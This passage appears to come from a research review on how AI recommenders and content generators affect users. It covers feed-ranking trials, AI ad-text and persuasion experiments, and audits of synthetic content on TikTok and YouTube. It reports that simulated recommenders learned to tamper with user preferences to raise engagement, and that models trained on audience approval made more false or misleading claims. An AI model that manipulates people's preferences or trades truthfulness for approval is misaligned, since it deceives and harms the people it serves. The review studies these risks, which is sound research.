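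The strategy didn't gain much, however. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then repeated whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. It also means that an operator might lose little by avoiding tampering, at least in this simulation.

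*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic ranker, which tried to maximise only the next response, with one that learned to maximise engagement over time. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that made the feed they expected more satisfying. Some preferences also made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. Each ranker could choose from only six mixes of content.

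The long-term ranker achieved an engagement score of 7.49, 31% higher than the myopic ranker's 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by users' initial preferences. The myopic ranker scored 1.99 and the long-term ranker −0.08, so users would originally have considered the long-term ranker's items worthless. When the researchers penalised the long-term ranker for moving people away from their initial preferences and from those they would have developed under a random feed, its engagement score fell to 5.28 and its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21.

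The myopic and long-term rankers had the same permissions and differed only in what the researchers trained them to maximise.

Even two kinds of item can be enough to move someone's opinions. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), every article takes a position of either +1 or −1, and the viewer's opinion lies somewhere between them. The recommender mostly repeats the position that has attracted more clicks and shows the other with a small probability ε. Two copies of the same viewer, one whose feed settles on +1 and one whose feed settles on −1, end up with opinions that differ on average by

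2γ(1 − 2ε) / (α + γ).

Here γ is the weight of the articles in her opinion, and α is the weight of her original opinion. If the two weights are equal and ε is 5%, the gap is 0.9 on a scale of width 2. The gap is the same whatever her original opinion was.

These results depend heavily on how the simulated people change their minds. Modellers either take a rule from existing theory or learn one from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains. Under one popular rule, biased assimilation, people take in content in a way that strengthens their existing beliefs. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites an earlier proof that a population following this rule almost surely polarises in the long run, even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. We therefore can't learn much about the harm a ranker does from such a model unless we compare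 the results with and without the ranker.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The simulations show that ranking is enough to change people's preferences if people respond in the assumed ways, but they are weak evidence about how real people respond.

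### What generation changes about tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering doesn't depend on who made the recommended item. A recommendation can change the viewer's opinions, and through them later clicks, in the same way whether the video was filmed or generated. A recommender can therefore have an incentive to tamper without generating anything, though generation may change how much it can gain by tampering.

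One way it could do so is by filling gaps. Suppose a feed earns more from people who distrust shop-bought bread than from people who just enjoy baking. To lead Nadia from enjoyment to distrust, a ranker needs a series of existing videos that each go slightly further than the last. A generator can make a missing video, in a style she trusts. The catalogue argument therefore applies to sequences as well as single items. A larger set of items allows more sequences, so the best manipulative sequence in X is at least as effective as the best one in C. Neither simulation included a generator, so they don't estimate how much more effective it might be.

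In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a related limit for AI that gives advice. The AI would choose only from a fixed list of safe answers and be rewarded for each answer separately, because answers that are safe alone could be dangerous in combination.

Generation could also weaken one incentive to tamper with users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them. A ranker with ten million football clips and forty clips about medieval rye bread may get more engagement by turning a rye bread enthusiast into a football fan. A generator could make more clips about rye bread instead. But the other incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe would remain, since people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones, however much content is available. So a generator might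 intensify unusual tastes rather than replace them.

### The dense-catalogue objection

A sceptic could say that all this matters little on a large platform, because its billions of items already include something very close to whatever a generator would make for Nadia, and the ranker only has to find it.

The objection is strong if only a few features of a video matter to her. Suppose ten yes-or-no features determine its appeal, such as whether it has music or shows the baker's face. There are 1,024 combinations, so a billion videos spread evenly would include nearly a million of each. If thirty features matter, the same catalogue has about one video per combination. If forty matter, it lacks more than 99.9% of them. Real catalogues aren't spread evenly, so popular combinations will have many videos and unusual ones will have none even when fewer features matter.

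The sceptic can also point out that ranking has room to improve. In the worked example, raising the correlation between predicted and true appeal from 0.5 to 0.7 improves the pick from a million items by about one standard deviation. The better generator adds as much, but better ranking doesn't require the platform to pay for new videos. This fits the gains Meta reported to investors in July 2026, which came mostly from better ranking.

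The best reply is that even an enormous catalogue has few items about any particular viewer. A catalogue of a billion items couldn't hold even one about each of the world's eight billion or so people. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a useful example, although they use it to show that identical clicks can have different causes. Alice and Bob both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. A ranker can find Alice plenty of other political articles. To give Bob more of what he wants, it needs more pictures of his friends, and only a few people are likely to take any. A generator with a handful of photos could put his friends on the cover of every article.

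The generator could use data the ranker may already have, such as Bob's contacts and the photos he lingers over. His feed would then need no new permission to show him a kind of content that no catalogue could offer.

The reply is weaker for social networks than for video libraries, because Bob's friends already post pictures of themselves and a ranker can show him those. It also assumes that Bob would be satisfied with a generated picture. He may click on his friends' photos because he wants to know what they have been doing, which he can't learn from a generated picture. If he knew the pictures were fake, he might lose interest in them, or trust the real ones less.

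## Experiments: changing the order and changing the content

Only an experiment could show whether Bob would keep clicking on generated pictures of his friends, or how much any feed gains by generating items instead of reordering existing ones. In large trials on real feeds, researchers have changed which existing posts people saw. In other trials, they have trained or instructed AI models to write text that would get a response. The outcomes measured range from clicks on an advert to opinions about the war in Ukraine, so most results can't be compared directly.

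### Turning the ranking algorithm off and on

Academics working with Meta ran the best-known ranking trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one trial, they gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others with the usual ranking. The trial ran from October to December 2020 and covered about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

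People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. According to the summary in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (George Washington University's IDDP, 2023), they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

Even so, the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The trial was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in polarization, so a big short-term effect is unlikely.

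A second trial removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to Scimex, a science news service. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, but their polarization didn't change significantly.

These results don't rule out a larger effect over many years. Each trial changed participants' feeds for a few months and left their friends' feeds alone, so if ranking had already influenced those friends, participants would still have heard their opinions.

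Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation for the lack of effect. Turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects of turning it on. They tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. They randomly assigned active US users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

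Turning on the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. An index combining policy priorities and views on current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from 0.04 to 0.21. For example, 41% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither partisanship nor affective polarization changed significantly.

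Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and 11.7% of people who switched to it followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People keep following such accounts after they turn the algorithm off, so the chronological feed still shows them those accounts' posts.

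This is a plausible explanation for the 2020 results, although X and Facebook are different platforms and the evidence for an effect comes from only 1,206 people. Those people had been using a feed that wasn't X's default, so they may differ from typical users. Still, a trial that removes a feature from long-standing users could miss effects the feature had when they first used it. The same would be true of a trial that removed generated videos from a feed people had used for a year.

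Neither chronological-feed trial isolates the effect of post order. X's algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so turning it on enlarges the pool of posts as well as changing their order.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A later trial on X came closer to changing only the order of posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that worked without X's help and reordered each person's feed before they saw it. The detailed figures appear in a preprint of the same trial, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

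A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as harmful to democracy, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

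The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days were a baseline of ordinary behaviour, and the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for the remaining seven. There were two experiments, each with its own control group. One pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. The other added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised the number by 23%.

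The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, since the final survey came the day after the trial ended and nobody knows whether the change lasted.

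Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness of about four to five points out of 100, but these changes no longer appeared in the survey taken after the trial.

The experiment that reduced hostile posts is the better test of ranking. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything", and participants who scrolled far enough could still find the posts. The other experiment added posts from other participants' feeds, so it changed the content as well as the order, although none of the posts were made for the trial. Adding about 11 posts a day had a similar effect to moving about 85 a day out of sight. The intervals are too wide to show that adding a post has more effect than moving one, but the result is a reason to test the two separately in future trials.

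Neither experiment significantly changed how often people opened X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. An operator that watched only engagement could therefore have changed people's feelings about the opposing political party without realizing it, and without most users noticing.

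### What a platform gains from better ranking

Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, platforms are usually trying to raise engagement. In July 2026, Meta told investors that its largest single improvement to Reels ranking had raised sessions on Instagram by 0.15%. If each of Instagram's two billion daily users opened the app once a day, that would mean three million more sessions a day.

The company reported this figure itself, without describing the test or giving its length or margin of error. The figure counts visits to the whole app, so it doesn't measure how the new ranking affected people's opinions or wellbeing. It suggests that even a major ranking release changes total visits by a fraction of a percent.

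### Training a model to write ads people click

Meta has also trained a generator on people's responses and tested it on real users. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests alternatives to an advertiser's text. The advertiser picks up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that do best. The first models behind the tool learned by imitating good rewrites, while the new one, AdLlama, also learned from clicks.

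The training began with old advertising data. Many advertisers had run the same ad with several texts while keeping the picture and the target audience fixed. When one text got a higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click), the text was the most likely reason. Suppose a bakery ran one photo of a loaf with two captions, "Fresh bread daily" and "Still warm at 7 a.m.", and people clicked on the second more often. The pair becomes one training example, with the second caption marked as the winner.

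From many such pairs, the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a text and gives it a score r. Under the standard method they used, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that text A beats text B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to predict the actual winners as well as possible. The researchers also tried a model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart.

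The reward model then took the place of the public. AdLlama wrote a text, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning method called PPO adjusted AdLlama to make high-scoring texts more likely. The quantity it maximised was

score − β × drift − α × length.

Drift measures how far AdLlama's writing has moved from the starting model's, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. Without the drift penalty, a model can start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write ads that are too long.

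Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to the best imitation model for ten weeks in early 2024. AdLlama raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this increase. The number of times people saw the ads didn't change.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, without creating more ads. The delivery system therefore had more versions of each ad to choose from, which could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from better texts and how much came from having more of them.

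Both groups had a generator, so the trial measured only the value of training one on responses. In theory, this training is how a generator could beat a very large catalogue. Here it worked after a single round on past data. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would create a continuing loop. In this trial, an advertiser still had to approve each text, and the reward model learned what Facebook users in general clicked on, not what one person did. AdLlama therefore had only part of arrangement 4, in which the platform makes items for one viewer and learns from her responses.

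Both models could only suggest text to an advertiser, so a permission-based rating would give them the same score.

### When approval rewards false claims

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views, ads and variations, so their results can't show whether the ads became less truthful as they became more attractive. El and Zou (2025) looked for that side effect in *Moloch's Bargain*, but with simulated audiences.

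The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: selling a product from its description, campaigning for a candidate from a biography, and writing a social media post about a news article. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the writing model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

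After training, the researchers compared each model's messages with those of its untrained version. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators validated its checks. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A win rate of 50% would mean that the trained and untrained models did equally well.

| Task | Model | Contests won by trained model | False or misleading messages, before and after |
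|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A ranker might have spread an existing post with that error, but here the generator introduced it.

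The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. About 95% of its posts therefore still passed the check. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task while its posts became more popular, so winning approval doesn't always require more disinformation. Llama started with a much higher rate than Qwen, and the two rates were close after training.

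Some paired numbers in the abstract also come from different models. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation. Qwen gained only 2.4 percentage points in votes under the training that produced that rise.

The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o mini can't buy a phone case, discover that it isn't made of silicone and stop trusting the seller. It may also choose messages with specific details more often than people would, which would reward a model for inventing them. El and Zou ran one test with people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result for sales. They didn't test the election or social media messages on people, although false messages were more common in those areas, and the sales test didn't establish whether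 false claims caused people's preference.

The experiment is good evidence that training a model on approval can make it less truthful as a side effect, but much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in a feed with real viewers, moderators and competing posts.

### Persuasion in conversation

Trials with real people have found that AI-written text can be more persuasive than text by skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, though none of the experiments involved a feed. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a person or an AI system. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

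The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a non-political topic. AI moved it 4.6 points more.

In a fourth experiment, the AI system Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by an average of about 7p, and Claude raised them by 21p.

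Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims, on average about 12 per conversation, down from 37. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims seem to have helped too.

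The advantage may not carry over to a feed, however. A debater has to type every claim herself, but a ranker can draw on millions of videos that people have already made, so a feed has a fast supply of material even without a generator. The viewer can still watch only one clip at a time. The platform also can't answer a viewer's objections unless it generates the next clip in reply. It could do this under arrangement 4, which would make the feed a little more like a conversation.

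The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments. Among those who responded, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. A feed might sustain the effect by repeating the message every day, but these experiments didn't test repetition.

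Hackenburg and colleagues warn that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, because the number of views varies much more between items than the effect of each view. A video that reaches a hundred times as many people as another will probably change more minds, even if it is half as persuasive. This supports including reach in a video's risk rating, whether a person or a model made it.

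### Comparing the two kinds of trial

The 2-degree change from reordering posts on X and the 13-point change from talking to an AI are not directly comparable, even though both scales run from 0 to 100. The X experiment measured feelings about millions of political opponents after a week of ordinary browsing, while the AI experiment measured agreement with the exact policy that the AI had just spent several minutes defending. The numbers would differ greatly even if generated and human-made text were equally persuasive.

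Ad clicks are the closest thing to an outcome measured for both ranking and generating. Training the text generator on clicks raised click-through rates on Facebook by 6.7%. In July 2026, Meta reported that improvements in how its systems understand users and match ads to them had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3%. By these figures, training the generator had about as large an effect as better matching.

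The comparison is rough, because the ranking figure is a company claim without a published method and combines several changes. It is based on total clicks, which can also rise if people see more ads, while the text trial measured clicks per view. The results are also two years apart. They don't suggest that a trained generator has a much larger effect than a better ranker, but this remains possible for video, where Meta hasn't published a comparable test.

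### A trial that would separate ranking from generation

Separate trials differ in their participants, outcomes and dates, so comparing them can't settle the matter. A better experiment would vary both ranking and generation by randomly assigning similar viewers to four groups. Two groups would get a ranked feed and two a chronological one. Within each pair, one group would see only human-made items, and the other would also see items from the platform's generator. Everyone would use the same app over the same weeks and answer the same surveys.

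Here is a set of invented results, in minutes spent on the app per day.

| | Human-made items only | Human-made and generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20 | 19 |
| Ranked feed | 30 | 36 |

In this example, generated items reduce time on the chronological feed by one minute and increase it on the ranked feed by six. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 6 − (−1) = 7 minutes. These results would mean that the average generated clip is slightly worse than a human-made one, but that some are very good and the ranker finds them. If the ranked groups instead spent 30 and 31 minutes, generation would add little to what ranking already does, as the dense-catalogue objection predicts.

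None of the trials described here includes all four groups. The ranking trials on Facebook, Instagram and X didn't introduce a generator. Jiang and colleagues had a ranker and a generator in both groups. Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI writers but had no ranker. El and Zou also had no ranker and, for the most part, no real people.

The four-group design would leave two questions about generation open. The first is whether any gain comes from generation itself or just from having more items. A fifth group could answer this if its ranked feed received the same number of new human-made videos. The second is whether the generator needs to learn from viewers. Researchers could test this by giving one group clips from a fixed generator and another group clips from a generator trained on that group's responses. This comparison matters more for arrangement 4, and AdLlama's results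 suggest that training on responses could make a difference.

Trials should measure more than time on the app. Piccardi and colleagues changed participants' feelings without detectably changing engagement, and El and Zou found that approval and accuracy can move in opposite directions. A useful trial would also survey opinions, check a sample of items for false claims and contact people again months later. It would work best with new users, because people on X responded so differently to gaining the algorithmic feed than to losing it.

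Viewers could also affect each other. If a viewer sends a generated clip to a friend in the group meant to see only human-made videos, the groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or circles of friends to the same group. This still wouldn't fully capture how human creators respond. For example, a baker who loses viewers to generated baking videos might stop filming.

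The trial would need to be fairly large by academic standards, though tiny for a platform with billions of users. If the interaction were 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift in political opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found, researchers would need about 8,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming four equal groups and no statistical adjustments. To detect a difference of the same size between the two ranked groups, they would need about 4,400 people across all four groups.

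Outside researchers might be able to run a version with text posts. Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that inserted posts into people's feeds on X, and the same method could insert posts written by a model. Participants would have to agree to see them, which might change how they reacted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, so disclosure might not distort a test of whether the posts change opinions. Disclosure could still affect whether people like the posts, particularly if the posts look like photographs of their friends.

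## Audits: how much synthetic content feeds show

An audit observes a feed as it is, whereas a trial changes it for some users. To measure synthetic content, auditors collect items from a platform and judge how many an AI model made. The shares published since 2025 vary from about 3% to 59%, largely because the auditors sampled different things.

### Kapwing's new accounts

The highest figure comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in June 2026 with data from May. Kapwing opened one new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos on the app's main feed (the For You page), and classed 294 of them (59%) as slop, a common name for careless, mass-produced AI content. It did the same on YouTube Shorts for its earlier *AI Slop Report*, with data from October 2025, and classed 104 of 500 videos (21%) as slop.

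News reports often attach the 59% figure to a sample of 10,742 TikTok videos, but Kapwing took those videos from the pages of popular hashtags in 20 categories, not from the new account's feed. Slop made up 57.4% of the sampled videos in the Kids category, 35.0% in Science and Education, and 1.3% in Fashion. Under #cartoonkids, people had made only three of the 100 videos Kapwing checked.

The 59% figure comes from a single account. TikTok chooses a new user's videos partly by location and language and then adapts to what she does, so the 500 videos aren't independent draws. The margin of error for independent draws, about four percentage points either way, therefore doesn't apply, and another new account might have seen far less slop, or more.

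Kapwing doesn't report the account's country or how long each video stayed on screen. Viewing time matters because TikTok treats watching as a sign of interest, so a reviewer who lingers on a clip to work out whether it is AI-generated may be shown more like it. Academic audits usually automate the viewing and collect more data. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each automated account watched about 500 videos a day, as many as Kapwing's account saw in total, for roughly a week.

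Kapwing also judged the videos by eye and gives no error rate. It defines slop as low-quality content meant to farm views or sway opinion, but it counted any video with obvious AI visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had AI scripts and voiceovers. A careful AI animation could therefore count as slop, while a realistic AI clip could pass as human-made. Constantin (2026) notes in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* that Kapwing is a video-editing platform. A striking number is good publicity for such a company, so its results warrant some caution.

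The claim that TikTok shows three times as much slop as YouTube is even weaker. It relies on a comparison of one account on each platform, seven months apart, while video generators were spreading quickly. The studies do show that a new user can see a lot of synthetic content on either platform without looking for it.

### Counts from search results

The non-profit AI Forensics avoided personalised feeds for this reason. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags on politics, history, health and the pope. They ran the searches in June 2025 from new accounts set up for Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged each of the top 30 results without seeing its labels or hashtags. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of items and discussed those cases one by one.

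On TikTok, 344 of the 1,410 results, or 24%, contained AI-generated images or video. The reviewers couldn't decide about another 3.65%, so the share would be 28% if those were all synthetic. On Instagram, the report's table lists 19 synthetic results out of 690, or 3%, although its text gives 4.9%. The reviewers' disagreement rate across both platforms was 4%, which is larger than the 3% in the table, so the Instagram result shows little more than that its share was much lower than TikTok's.

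Hashtag searches provide better evidence than a single feed, but their scope is narrower. People who search for #history aren't typical TikTok viewers, and the choice of hashtag changes the result a lot. In one round of searches, more than half of the Polish results for the pope were synthetic. In Spain, the equivalent hashtag, #papa, brought up many videos about fathers.

The marketing agency Hallam reviewed more than 1,000 top TikTok videos for 25 search terms about subjects such as health, money and education, and classed one in five as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The average for health terms, which included "fitness", was 40%, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*. Kapwing found that only 1.6% of the content under popular fitness hashtags was slop. Hallam's broader definition, which includes AI assistance, and its use of search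 terms rather than hashtags could each explain part of the gap.

The best-known evidence for Facebook is journalism. 404 Media's *Zuckerberg*, an article on Meta's October 2024 investor call, drew on a year of reporting about people who posted AI-generated spam on Facebook to make money. It attributed the spam's spread to Meta's recommender, which put strangers' posts into people's feeds because those posts raised engagement. The article also cited increases of 8% in time spent on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. It didn't estimate how many recommended posts were synthetic, and neither increase measures the effect of AI posts alone.

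Vibes accepts only synthetic content, as Sora did until it closed, so counting synthetic items on Vibes would be pointless. Auditors would learn more by following clips from Vibes into Instagram and Facebook, where they compete with filmed videos.

### Who made the videos

Auditors can identify a clip as synthetic without knowing who started the generation or whose tool made it. Clips from TikTok's own generator (arrangement 2) can look identical to clips that people made with another company's tool and uploaded (arrangement 1).

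In the June searches, 121 of 140 different synthetic videos on TikTok came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-generated. Stanusch and colleagues call these "Agentic AI Accounts" because they appear to be partly or fully automated. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 such accounts from mid-August to mid-September and found one that posted 70 times in a day. That pace strongly suggests automation, but it doesn't show whether a person chose each topic or left software running.

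Much of the slop in these audits may therefore have appeared in ranking-only feeds. This weakens one possible reason for giving a generating feed a higher risk score, namely that it shows people more synthetic content. A platform with no generator could show just as much if users upload enough of it.

### Uploads, items shown and viewing time

A statement such as "30% of TikTok is AI-generated" could refer to the share of uploads, of items shown or of viewing time, and these can differ widely. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos in a day, 300 of them synthetic. The feed shows 10,000 items, including repeats, and 2,000 of those are synthetic. Viewers watch each synthetic item for an average of 5 seconds and each human-made item for 10. Synthetic content then makes up 30% of uploads, 20% of items shown and about 11% of viewing time.

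| Quantity | Synthetic | Total | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 300 videos | 1,000 videos | 30% |
| Items shown | 2,000 items | 10,000 items | 20% |
| Viewing time | 10,000 seconds | 90,000 seconds | 11% |

Kapwing's 59% is a share of the items shown to one account. 9to5Mac's headline, *60% of TikTok videos are AI slop; 21% of YouTube ones*, presents it as a share of all videos. Kapwing itself erred in the other direction, with a heading that puts the new-user figure at one in three.

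The share of uploads that are AI-generated is hard to estimate from outside the platforms. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but that figure comes without the total number of videos uploaded, and it excludes synthetic videos that neither TikTok nor their creators labelled.

None of these counts measures how long people watched, including the total of more than 4.5 billion views for the 354 accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed. That total also can't be scaled up to all of TikTok, because the researchers found the accounts through a feed they had trained to show AI content by watching synthetic videos to the end and skipping the rest.

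Real users' records could provide both missing measurements. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes studies in which people requested their own data under EU privacy law and gave it to researchers. Auditors could check a random sample of the videos in such records for synthetic content and estimate its share of the items shown to ordinary people. If the records included watch times, auditors could also estimate its share of viewing time.

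The same paper found that TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings stay valid only briefly. A count from June 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to TikTok's feed in late 2026, even if it was accurate at the time.

### Whether rankers favour synthetic items

A high share of synthetic items in a feed could mean that the ranker favours them or simply that it receives a lot of them. One way to separate these explanations is to compare the shares of items shown and uploads:

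exposure ratio = synthetic share of items shown / synthetic share of uploads.

In the invented example, the ratio is 20% / 30%, or about 0.67, so the feed shows synthetic videos less often than their share of uploads would suggest. If Kapwing's 59% held for TikTok generally, the ratio would be 1 with 59% of uploads synthetic and 5.9 with only 10% synthetic. Nobody outside TikTok knows which figure is closer to the truth. Kapwing acknowledges the same gap in knowledge in its YouTube study, calling the cause "a mystery that only Google can answer".

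That study also found that 278 of 15,000 leading YouTube channels posted only slop, according to *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, a repost of a press report. That is 1.9% of channels, but it isn't directly comparable to the 21% of videos in the new account's feed that were slop. The study counted the top 100 channels in each country, while the feed could also draw on every other channel. Channels also differ in how much they post, and many that aren't wholly AI-generated still post some synthetic videos.

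AI videos are cheaper to make, so AI accounts can post more of them and get more viral hits even if the ranker treats every video equally. Suppose every video has a one in 1,000 chance of going viral. The busiest account that Stanusch and colleagues followed posted 374 videos in a month, so it would have about a 31% chance of at least one hit. A baker who films four videos a month would have a 0.4% chance.

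The account data only partly fit this picture. The correlation between the number of uploads and views was 0.20, so differences in upload numbers accounted for about 4% of the variation in views. None of the ten accounts that uploaded most was among the ten most viewed. Posting more gives an account more chances to succeed, but a few very successful videos seem to matter more than the number of uploads.

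Stanusch and colleagues found no strong link between a video's position in the search results and whether it was synthetic. This is slight evidence that the ranking does not favour synthetic videos. But they compared only videos that had already reached the top 30, so their analysis would miss any advantage that helped synthetic videos get there.

They also found that people shared synthetic videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos. If TikTok's ranker rewards shares, as X's does, it could favour synthetic videos even with no information about how videos were made. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes this process, in which a recommender treats likes and shares of AI content as evidence of interest.

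The platforms could settle much of this with their own records. They could check random samples of uploads and of items shown for synthetic content, then calculate the exposure ratio. If it were above 1, they could compare synthetic and human-made videos with the same predicted engagement. If the synthetic ones still got more views, something other than predicted engagement would be increasing their exposure. If the gap disappeared, the ranker would be promoting videos based on predicted engagement, as designed, though viewers might still dislike the result.

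### Labels

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed 27 social media platforms and found that their most common approaches to AI-generated content were labelling and ordinary content moderation. The platforms differ on what counts as AI-generated. TikTok includes anything AI generated or modified, whereas Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork, counts only works made entirely or mostly by AI.

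The online publication Indicator tested platforms' AI labels by posting images and videos it had made with AI tools, so it knew every item was synthetic and didn't have to rely on detection. In October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of its 516 posts, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

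These results are probably better than what the platforms achieve with ordinary synthetic content, because many of the files carried hidden data about their origin. A platform can read such data automatically if it looks for the right kind. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised all the files made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Files from generators that add no such data would be harder to detect.

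In the sample of automated accounts on TikTok, 55% of the AI-generated posts had no label or other disclosure. Creators had added nearly all the labels, and TikTok's own general AI label was on only 1.38% of posts. Even a correct label may be easy to miss. In June 2025, Instagram didn't show its AI label on the web and often put it behind an extra tap in the phone app.

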